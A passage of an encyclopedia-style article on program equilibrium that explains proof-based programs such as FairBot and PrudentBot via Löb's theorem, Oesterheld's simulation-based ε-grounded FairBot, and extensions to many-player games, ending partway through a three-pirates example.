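# Oesterheld's robust program equilibrium: cooperation by simulation instead of proof

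## Program games and cooperation by proof

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory for games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other programs' source code and then chooses an action. Because a program can make its action depend on the code it reads, players can reach stable cooperation in games where they would otherwise fail to. The earliest programs that achieve this, from the 1980s, cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Later researchers looked for more robust programs and tried two methods. One is to have each program search for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. The other is simulation, in which a program runs its opponent to see what it does. The proof method came first, and much of the case for simulation is a response to it. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist now at Carnegie Mellon University, used simulation in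 *Robust program equilibrium* (2019). His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with readable programs

Most of this work starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players can either cooperate, which raises the other's payoff by 3, or defect, which raises their own by 1. Each cares only about their own payoff. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

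| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore dominates, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. It gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

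In a program game, each player submits a program to play this game for them. In the version in Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", possibly at random. The table then gives the payoffs. Some programs never halt, so the rules must either ban them or assign them a default action such as defection. Programs also need to refer to their own source code. The rules can supply it, or the programmer can write a quine, a program that reproduces its own text.

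A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program. Two copies of DefectBot, the program that always defects, still form one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that any equilibrium of the original game in which the players do not randomise also gives a program equilibrium, since each player can submit a program that ignores its input and plays the equilibrium action. Readable code adds further equilibria, some of them much better.

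Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988), Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), who coined the term "program equilibrium", all described essentially the same cooperative program. The program, which later literature calls CliqueBot, compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent defects and the player who switched can earn at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch.

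The same device supports far more than mutual cooperation. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz both proved folk theorems, which characterise the payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium. A player's minimax payoff is the most that player can secure when all the others act to minimise it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because an opponent's harshest action is to defect, and the best reply is to defect as well. Tennenholtz showed that a pair of payoffs can arise in program equilibrium exactly when some pair of strategies, possibly random ones, produces it and each player gets at least their minimax payoff. Players can reach such payoffs by submitting identical programs that play the agreed strategies if the opponent's program is the same and otherwise hold the opponent to the minimax payoff.

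The agreement need not be fair. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes an agreement in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With the payoffs above, the first averages 3.4 and the second 1.8. The second player accepts this because any other program would trigger permanent defection and bring at most 1. But the theorem rules out an agreement in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects, since the cooperator would get 0 and could do better by defecting.

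All of this depends on an exact comparison of text. If both players intend to submit CliqueBot but one types an extra space, the comparison fails, both programs defect, and both players get 1. The same happens if one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on one text, but players who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart and for more complicated tasks, are unlikely to match character for character.

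Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, liken a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. They note that one could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but someone would have to work out in advance, outside the program, which opponents belong on it. Researchers call a program robust when it still cooperates despite harmless differences in the opponent's code. The word has no formal definition in this literature, as Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan. Informally, it means that a program should respond to what its opponent does rather than to how the opponent's code is written.

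### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program can respond to its opponent's behaviour by running the opponent's program and copying its action, but two programs that do this to each other never finish, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. Barasz and colleagues instead proposed FairBot, which searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. Later authors also call it Löbian FairBot, or DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs and proofs because both are strings of characters, and any string can be encoded as a number.

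FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, because CooperateBot is so short that a proof of its cooperation is easy to find. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no sound proof can show that DefectBot cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though most people predict that they won't. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, and neither has code for going first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting a version of this problem to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. About 95% of them predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect. Vladimir Slepnev first showed the cooperation result in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

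Write □P for the statement "P has a proof in PA", and PA ⊢ P for the fact that PA proves P. Löb's theorem is then:

If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

In words, if PA can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then PA can prove P. PA cannot prove □P → P for every P, even though it seems obvious that whatever has a proof is true. For example, if P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. In this case Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that PA can prove its own consistency only if it can also prove 0 = 1.

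The proof that two FairBots cooperate is short. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The two FairBots may have different code.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if A has a proof, and PA can verify this from the code. So PA ⊢ □A → B, and likewise PA ⊢ □B → A.
2. Combining the two gives PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and".
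3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Chaining step 3 to step 2 gives PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. This is the condition of Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in the place of P. Therefore PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

Since PA proves both statements, each program's search succeeds and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids an infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, as Critch and colleagues explain. One expects a regress if one pictures the proof as a kind of simulation, in which proving that FairBot cooperates requires proving that it proves that the other proves, without end. Let M stand for mutual cooperation. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, then M". Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can then confirm that the proof exists, and from this and Ψ it can prove M. A proof of M causes the programs to cooperate,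 so M is true. Therefore, if Ψ has a proof, then M, which is what Ψ means. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so Ψ has a proof, and M follows. The argument is finite, and neither program runs the other.

The argument that two copies of FairBot cooperate doesn't depend on cooperation being the good outcome. Critch and colleagues also define a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. This program sounds more generous than FairBot, but the same argument with the two actions swapped shows that two copies of it defect against each other when given enough room to search. The programmer therefore has to make the program look for a proof of the outcome they want.

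FairBot's cooperation is also safe. FairBot cooperates only when it has found a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates, and if PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then the opponent does cooperate. FairBot therefore never gets the payoff of 0, and its opponent never gets 4. A player facing FairBot can earn 3 by submitting a program that provably cooperates, or at most 1 otherwise, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

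FairBot's cooperation is more robust than CliqueBot's. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues point out that they need not even search the same proof system, as long as both systems can prove everything that some suitable common system proves. However, FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against an opponent that would cooperate but whose code is too complicated for anyone to prove this.

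Barasz and colleagues place FairBot in a wider class of programs called modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on the provability of statements about how its opponent acts against it and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. If PA can prove that two opponents always act alike, a modal agent treats them alike, even if their source code differs. CliqueBot does not, so it is not a modal agent. The outcome of a match between two modal agents can be computed from the logical formulas that define them, and two members of the team wrote software that does this.

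### CIMCIC and PrudentBot

FairBot needs an unconditional proof that the opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues propose a program with a weaker requirement, CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". It searches for a proof of the statement "if CIMCIC cooperates with this opponent, then the opponent cooperates with CIMCIC", and defects if it finds none. Showing that copies cooperate takes no advanced logic. When CIMCIC faces an exact copy, the two halves of the conditional are the same sentence, and "if P, then P" is trivial to prove. If the copy differs only in its spacing, the proof needs one more step, showing that spaces make no difference. CIMCIC is as safe as FairBot, because whenever it cooperates, the first half of the conditional is true, and soundness then guarantees the second.

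Both programs cooperate with CooperateBot, and so get 3 when defecting would have given them 4. Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue against seeing this as a virtue. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect others, while the virus "could" mutate into something nastier but does not. Formally, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks the patient should infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. Critch and colleagues are interested in programs that defect against CooperateBot for a different reason, which is that such programs might drive CooperateBots out of a mixed population and so make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

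PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, adds a second test. It cooperates only if there is a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof in a stronger system, PA+1, that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

The second test needs the extra axiom because it can require proving that another program's proof search fails. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA does prove that DefectBot defects, so a proof of the opposite would make PA inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything. Proving that FairBot's search fails therefore requires the assumption that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 includes it as an axiom.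 If PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, it could not cooperate with a copy of itself. With PA+1, FairBot and PrudentBot both pass the second test, PA can verify that they pass, and the rest of the argument is the same circle of implications as between two FairBots. PrudentBot thus cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and no program can exploit it if PA is sound.

Barasz and colleagues prove that any modal agent that looks only at how its opponent acts towards the agent itself, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with CooperateBot, because both opponents provably cooperate with it. To cooperate with FairBot in this way and still defect against CooperateBot, a modal agent must therefore test how its opponent acts towards a third program. PrudentBot does not do best against every set of opponents, since one can always write an opponent that punishes a particular trait.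 For example, an opponent could cooperate only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

### Searches with a length limit

FairBot as defined so far is not strictly a program. No algorithm can decide whether PA proves any given statement, so a search that found no proof would run forever and never reach the instruction to defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) instead uses FairBot_k, which checks only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates. FairBot_k always halts, but checking every string up to that length takes time exponential in k.

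The limit again makes it unclear whether two FairBots cooperate, because the proof that they do might not fit within it. Raising k does not obviously help, since the statement to prove is about a program that contains k. Critch resolved this with a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let □ₙP mean "P has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough, which for realistic proof systems means faster than the logarithm of k. If the system proves, for all k, that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

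For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy, and f(k) is k. FairBot_k is written so that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, p(k) is true. The theorem therefore applies, and the two programs cooperate when k is above the threshold. One general argument covers all large values of k, and applying it to a particular value mainly adds the characters needed to write k, which has about log k digits. The proof eventually fits because its length grows far more slowly than the limit. If k is too small for any useful proof, both programs defect.

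Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different proof-length limits. If both limits are large enough, any two programs that cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof of the opponent's cooperation will cooperate with each other. Each program's limit is higher for opponents with longer code. Critch and colleagues prove the corresponding self-play result for CIMCIC, so it too works as a program that halts.

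PrudentBot is harder to adapt to bounded proof searches. Barasz and colleagues expected all their agents to have bounded counterparts that behave the same way, but Critch and colleagues were less sure and listed a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues, who formalised the bounded theory in the proof assistant Lean, trace the difficulty to the test against DefectBot. With length limits, there is no stronger system to use for the test, only a larger limit. The test needs a proof that a search through proofs of up to k characters fails, which requires proving that no contradiction can be derived in about k characters. Such a proof always exists, because the check is finite, but whether it can fit into about k characters is an unsolved problem in logic.

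## The ε-grounded FairBot and how it compares with proof

If two programs each run the other and copy its action, they loop forever. If one player submitted first, that player could safely submit a program that copies its opponent this way, and the second player would then do best by submitting one that cooperates. But in a program game both players submit at once, so a program that simulates its opponent needs a way to end the loop.

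### Simulation that halts

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, which appeared in print in 2019, broke the loop by making the program occasionally cooperate without looking:

```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    return opponent(ε-grounded FairBot)
```

The last line runs the opponent's program on the ε-grounded FairBot's source code and returns the resulting action. Here ε is small, for example 0.05.

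The ε-grounded FairBot had already appeared in a 2013 comment on an online forum, under the name MimicBot. Jessica Taylor later described NicerBot, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. NicerBot gets that probability from a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about how programs behave, including programs that use the oracle. The ε-grounded FairBot needs no oracle because it runs the opponent once and copies the result.

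Suppose both players submit the ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05. Player 1's program cooperates immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs player 2's program, which does the same with player 1's program, and so on. The probability that the chain is still going after n steps is 0.95ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. It makes (1 − ε)/ε further calls on average, which is 19 here.

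The two programs cooperate every time, not just 5% of the time. A chain can end only at the line that returns "cooperate", and every program further up the chain copies the action it receives. The players can choose different values of ε, and one of them can even set it to zero, since the chain will still end in the other player's program.

### Why neither player gains by switching

Suppose a player faces the ε-grounded FairBot and submits a program that defects against it with probability q. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)(1 − q), which simplifies to 1 − q(1 − ε). In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 3 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 if they defect themselves. The player's expected payoff is therefore

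3[1 − q(1 − ε)] + q = 3 − q(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, the bracketed term on the right is positive, so any defection lowers the player's payoff and the best choice is q = 0. At exactly 2/3 the player is indifferent, and above 2/3 defection raises the payoff. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium as long as neither ε exceeds 2/3. Oesterheld restates this result in his 2022 note.

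DefectBot, for which q = 1, earns 1 + 3ε, while the ε-grounded FairBot earns 1 − ε against it. A smaller ε gives DefectBot less but makes the chain of simulations longer:

| ε | Average further calls against a copy | DefectBot's payoff | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

Proof-based FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so in this respect it is slightly safer.

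The equilibrium depends on how the program uses ε. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a forum post from about 2017, describes NicerBot as cooperating with a probability ε higher than its opponent's, and argues that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. An opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε gets certain cooperation in return, so it can defect with probability ε without reducing NicerBot's cooperation. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem because it cooperates with certainty only if its opponent does.

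In a program game, a program cannot cheat by cooperating when it is simulated and defecting when its action counts. Its only inputs are the source code of the program it faces and, if it randomises, some random numbers. When the ε-grounded FairBot simulates an opponent, it passes in its own source code, which is also what the opponent receives in the actual game, so the opponent cooperates with the same probability both times. In practice, the programs would also need to have no access to a clock or a count of nested calls, since either could reveal to a program that it is being simulated.

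### Playing against proof-based programs

Two players who write their programs separately might choose different methods, one proof and the other simulation. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that the two programs would still cooperate. Let E be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with proof-based FairBot, and F the statement that proof-based FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot.

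1. Proof-based FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent does, so PA ⊢ □E → F.
2. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent. If its opponent cooperates, both routes lead to cooperation, so PA ⊢ F → E.
3. Chaining these together gives PA ⊢ □E → E.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ E.

Proof-based FairBot therefore finds a proof of E and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too.

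The ε-grounded FairBot uses randomness, while most earlier work on proof-based programs dealt only with deterministic ones. Oesterheld therefore treats it as a deterministic program that receives an infinite string of random bits. If ε is 1/32, for instance, the program cooperates outright when the first five bits are all zero. The proof then has only two cases, strings that start with five zeros and strings that don't, so it works in PA without a theory of probability. Proving in PA that two ε-grounded FairBots halt with probability 1 would be subtler, but the compatibility results don't depend on it.

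The argument that the ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC cooperate doesn't need Löb's theorem. CIMCIC looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. That implication follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's code, so CIMCIC finds the proof and cooperates.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot. The original PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot defects against it. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The ε-grounded FairBot does so with probability 1 − ε, so the two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, for example, they cooperate when θ is 0.9 but not when it is 0.99. The threshold must be above zero, because otherwise PrudentBot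 would cooperate with CooperateBot, which the test is meant to prevent.

If ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, any pairing of proof-based FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates and is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is incompatible with all four because it defects against programs whose code differs from its own. They defect in return, except that the ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates unconditionally.

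These results are for idealised programs that can search every proof in PA. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem gives reason to expect that proof-based FairBot would behave the same way with a limit on proof length. It is less clear whether this holds for PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues noted in a 2021 update to their paper that the bounded versions of its results had yet to be proved.

Oesterheld takes the compatibility of the four programs as evidence that they are robust, since they tolerate differences in method as well as in wording. But robustness is still only an informal idea. Oesterheld told Filan that when he and his co-authors presented later work at a conference, a game theorist found this strange. The idea that a program should respond only to its opponent's behaviour also does not by itself explain why two differently worded CliqueBots ought to cooperate, because they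 do behave differently. Each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's.

It is also unclear how harshly a robust program should treat an opponent with small lapses, such as one that cooperates only 95% of the time. The ε-grounded FairBot responds in proportion. With ε = 0.05, it cooperates with this opponent about 95% of the time, and the opponent earns about 2.91 instead of 3. Proof-based FairBot defects because it finds no proof that the opponent will cooperate.

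### What each method requires

The main practical argument for simulation is that it works on programs that nobody understands. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, but the ε-grounded FairBot only has to run the network. Filan suggested to Oesterheld that the proof-based work is best seen as a model of agents whose beliefs about each other are good but may fall short of proofs. Oesterheld agreed, but this reading depends on something like Löb's theorem holding for such beliefs, and Filan did not know whether it does.

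Simulation requires running the opponent on an input of one's choice, which isn't always possible even when the opponent is transparent. Oesterheld gives the example of a government with a rule against negotiating with terrorists. Other governments can read the rule and reason about what it implies, but they cannot run the government to see what it does.

The methods also differ in running time. Filan objected that two ε-grounded FairBots waste computation by calling each other repeatedly, and waste more as ε shrinks, whereas two proof-based programs only need to find one proof. Oesterheld broadly agreed. He suggested that a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, could detect that the chain of calls must end in "cooperate" and that every later step copies this action. It could then return "cooperate" without making any calls. This shortcut is itself a simple kind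 of proof about the two programs, although it doesn't need a general proof search. Proof-based programs save time only if they find the proof without checking every string up to the length limit.

Time limits cause trouble for both methods. With ε = 0.05, about one chain in twenty needs about 60 or more further calls, so a strict limit will sometimes cut off a simulation that would have ended in cooperation. Filan took part in a tournament in which entrants submitted short JavaScript programs and the organisers disqualified any that ran for too long. He found that simple checks of the opponent's text were better than nothing there, although robust programs are meant to replace methods of that kind.

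### An attempt to avoid nested simulation

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a 2026 forum post, describes an attempt to get the benefits of simulation without the long chain of calls. The program was meant to check whether its opponent is "nice", meaning that the opponent won't try to exploit a program it believes will cooperate. It would then cooperate with nice opponents and defect against all others. A program that does this is itself nice, so copies of it should recognise each other and cooperate.

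The simplest version runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. The ε-grounded FairBot passes this test after two nested calls. But an exploiter can also pass, by first running the program it faces with no opponent as input. CooperateBot ignores its input and cooperates, so the exploiter cooperates with it and passes the test. The testing program crashes because it has no opponent to run, and the exploiter then defects. An opponent can always tell a test against CooperateBot from the real game, because it can read the code of the program it faces. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by testing the opponent against the ε-grounded FairBot itself.

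The next version inspects the opponent's code instead of running it. It replaces the opponent's calls to the inspecting program with the answer "cooperate", then checks whether the edited code could still defect. The ε-grounded FairBot is easy to check because both of its branches return "cooperate" after the edit. An exploiter could take advantage of the edit by calling the inspector on DefectBot and defecting unless the result is "cooperate". The inspector actually defects against DefectBot, so the exploiter would defect, but its edited code would appear to cooperate. The post therefore replaces only calls that run the inspector on the opponent itself. It also has to ban disguised versions of these calls, such as calls to a copy of the inspector under another name.

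Even if all of this worked, two failures would remain:

- **The inspector defects against its own copy.** The copy inspects its opponent's code and never runs the opponent directly, so there is no call to replace. The analysis can't settle what the copy will do, and both programs defect.
- **A nice opponent can still defect.** The post describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if time runs out. The edit removes the slow simulation, so the inspector judges BudgetBot to be nice and cooperates. In the real game BudgetBot may run out of time and defect, leaving the inspector with 0.

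The failure against a copy is more damaging because two inspectors end up with the mutual defection that the scheme was supposed to prevent. BudgetBot's time limit is also a problem for the ε-grounded FairBot. One commenter suggested giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, some of which it could pass to the simulations it starts.

### The CooperateBot objection

Like proof-based FairBot and CIMCIC, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would give it a higher payoff. Filan raised this in his interview with Oesterheld, published in February 2026. His objection, similar to the cold virus example, was that most things in the world are not agents, and a program shouldn't give up payoff to something like a water bottle.

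Oesterheld replied that whether to defect against CooperateBot depends on where the opponent came from. If someone who knows the field appears to have submitted CooperateBot, it may be part of a larger plan. For example, a player could choose at random from a list of programs that starts with CooperateBot, where each later program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. Defecting against CooperateBot gains 1 if the player drew CooperateBot, but loses at least 2 if the player drew the next program on the list. If the two are about equally likely, defecting lowers the expected payoff. Tit for tat, which copies an opponent's last move in a repeated game, also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and people still consider it reasonable.

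This defence is weaker when many opponents are careless. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of the programs in a casual tournament fundamentally don't work, and he accepted that an entrant who wants to win should mostly try to exploit programs like CooperateBot. An added check could make the ε-grounded FairBot defect against any program that never looks at its opponent's code. Oesterheld considers such checks useful in a tournament but unsatisfying, and he calls PrudentBot's test against DefectBot "hacky" for similar reasons. How an opponent treats DefectBot can differ from how it would respond if this particular program defected.

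That second question is hard to test by simulation. In a repeated game, a player can defect once and see what happens, but a program game has only one round. Running the opponent against a version of this program that defects means running it against a different program, and the opponent can detect the difference. Oesterheld noted that the question would make more sense if programs could run each other without reading the code, because one could then replace every call to a program with "defect" and see what the opponent did.

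*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* sketches a program that solves the problem in an idealised setting. Each player receives a chain of accurate predictions of what the opponent will do, what the opponent predicts the player will do, and so on. A program that copies the first prediction acts much like the ε-grounded FairBot. A program that reads further can detect an opponent that predicts defection and cooperates anyway, so it can defect against CooperateBot while still cooperating with its own copy and with the simpler copying program. A commenter objected that real programs would have to produce these predictions themselves. They would also need to prove that the opponent follows the scheme and doesn't only appear to, and two programs that could do this could use the same kind of proof to cooperate directly.

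## From repeated-game strategies to programs for many players

Oesterheld's 2019 paper gives a general method for turning strategies for repeated games into programs for single-round games. Applied to tit for tat, the method produces the ε-grounded FairBot. This program sometimes cooperates without running its opponent, which corresponds to tit for tat cooperating in the first round. Otherwise, it runs its opponent and copies the simulated action, as tit for tat copies the opponent's last move.

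### The ε-grounded πBot

The general version replaces copying with a rule π, which specifies an opening action and a response to each action the opponent might take.

```
ε-grounded πBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return π(no previous action)
    return π(opponent(ε-grounded πBot))
```

In a game with several degrees of cooperation, for example, π could always respond with slightly more cooperation than it received.

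As with two ε-grounded FairBots, the chain of calls ends with an opening action, and each program earlier in the chain responds to the action its call returns. This is like a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, where only the final round's payoffs count.

Oesterheld proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies they come from. One such property is exploitability, which measures how much more an opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat gets 0 in the first round while the defector gets 4, and both get 1 in every later round. The game ends after the first round with probability ε, so the defector's expected payoff in the final round is 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε and tit for tat's is 1 − ε. These are also the expected payoffs of DefectBot and the ε-grounded FairBot, respectively, when they play each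 other.

The method covers only strategies that respond to the opponent's last move, which excludes two well-known ones that came up in Oesterheld's interview with Filan:

- **Win-stay lose-shift** repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. It needs to know its own last action as well as the opponent's.
- **Grim trigger** cooperates until the opponent defects once, and then defects forever. It needs the whole history, because a defection many rounds ago still matters.

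### Why running two programs fails

A program could find out its own last action by running itself as well as its opponent. In a three-player game, it would seem natural for a program to run both opponents. Either way, each program starts two simulations instead of one, so the calls can multiply faster than they end.

Suppose every program acts immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs two others. Let x be the probability that such a program halts. It halts immediately with probability ε, and otherwise it halts only if both simulations do, so

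x = ε + (1 − ε)x².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). If ε is below 1/2, the halting probability is the smaller one, ε/(1 − ε). The probability of halting with no nested calls is ε, which is less than ε/(1 − ε). To find the probability when one more level of calls is allowed, we substitute the previous probability into the right-hand side of the equation, and any value below ε/(1 − ε) gives another value below it. The halting probability therefore can't exceed ε/(1 − ε), however many levels are allowed.

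With ε = 0.05, the programs halt only about 5% of the time. Each call starts 1.9 further calls on average, so the tenth level has an average of about 600 calls. If ε were 1/2 or more, the programs would halt, but they would ignore the other players at least half the time.

In some games with three players, each program needs to simulate only one other player to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues' example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2. Each program can cooperate outright with probability ε, and otherwise pick one of the other two players at random, run that player's program and copy the action. If one player instead defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which includes defections they copy from each other. A player gains nothing by defecting as long as ε is at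 most 1/3.

This works because defecting punishes everyone, so the programs don't need to identify who defected first. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone a payoff of 3 by cooperating or take 8 for themselves by defecting. Player 1 can only move 3 from one of them to the other. A player who defects gains 5, so deterring player 2 takes two penalties. Player 2 loses 3 when player 3 defects and another 3 when player 1 moves it to player 3. But if player 1's program simulates player 2's and the result is "defect", player 2 may only be punishing player 3, so one simulation can't show which of them to punish.

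### Programs that halt together

Cooper and colleagues (AAAI 2025) ensure that the programs halt by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. As in Oesterheld's 2022 note, each program is deterministic and receives its randomness as input, here an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1. In the simplest setting, called shared randomness, every program receives the same list.

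```
correlated ε-grounded πBot(other programs, shared list):
    T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
    for t = 1 to T:
        run every program, including this one,
            on the shared list without its first T + 1 − t numbers
        record their actions as round t
    return π(rounds 1 to T)
```

T is the program's time step. Suppose that ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.05, so T is 3. The program then runs all the players' programs on three shortened lists:

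| Numbers removed | List the programs receive | Time step | Part in the repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02, … | 0 | Round 1, with no history |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.02, … | 1 | Round 2 |
| 1 | 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, … | 2 | Round 3 |
| 0 | 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, … | 3 | Round 4, the actual game |

Every simulation runs on an earlier time step than the program that started it, and programs on time step 0 start no simulations, so the nesting never goes deeper than T, however many players there are. A program also can't determine from its list whether it is being simulated, because a shortened list looks like any other random list. Similarly, a player in a repeated game that could end after any round doesn't know which round is the last.

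The programs halt with probability 1, but if they rerun identical calls, their expected running time is infinite for small ε. With three players and T = 10, a program would make about a million calls. Only 30 of them are distinct, one for each player at each of ten time steps. Memoization avoids this repetition by storing each call's result and reusing it. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is then finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided the rules π are quick to compute.

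### The link to repeated games

The rule π now receives everyone's actions in all earlier rounds, so it can be grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift or any other computable strategy for a repeated game. Suppose all players except possibly one submit these programs with the same ε, and the remaining program halts against them. Cooper and colleagues prove that each player's expected payoff is then ε times their expected total in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Such a game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so this amounts to the payoff per round. The remaining player's program always corresponds to some strategy in the repeated game, so that player can gain by deviating only if they could also gain by deviating in the repeated game.

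This leads to a folk theorem, which says that if players could reach certain payoffs by coordinating their actions with a shared random device, and those payoffs give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff, then some program equilibrium of these programs produces them when ε is small enough. In the proof, the players follow a fixed sequence of actions with the right average payoffs. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff from then on.

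Each program also has a private list of random numbers, which complicates the scheme. If a simulated program reads its private list, the simulation returns a special marker instead of an action. The other programs can then punish that program's player for using private randomness. Cooper and colleagues use reading the list as the test because no algorithm can decide in general whether the list affects a program's output.

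In a related construction, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) use a shared random device to make programs halt together, in a setting where players can commit to disclosing private information. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give the players a single device that simulates all of them at once. The programs above do roughly the same without a central device.

### Three pirates

Cooper and colleagues use a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces to illustrate the power and limits of simulation. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by running off with gold, or hire a lawyer.

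- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If anyone defects and fewer than two pirates hire a lawyer, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each. Everyone else gets 0, and any remaining gold falls into the sea.
- If one pirate hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.
- If two or more hire a lawyer, each pirate gets 9, whatever the third one does.

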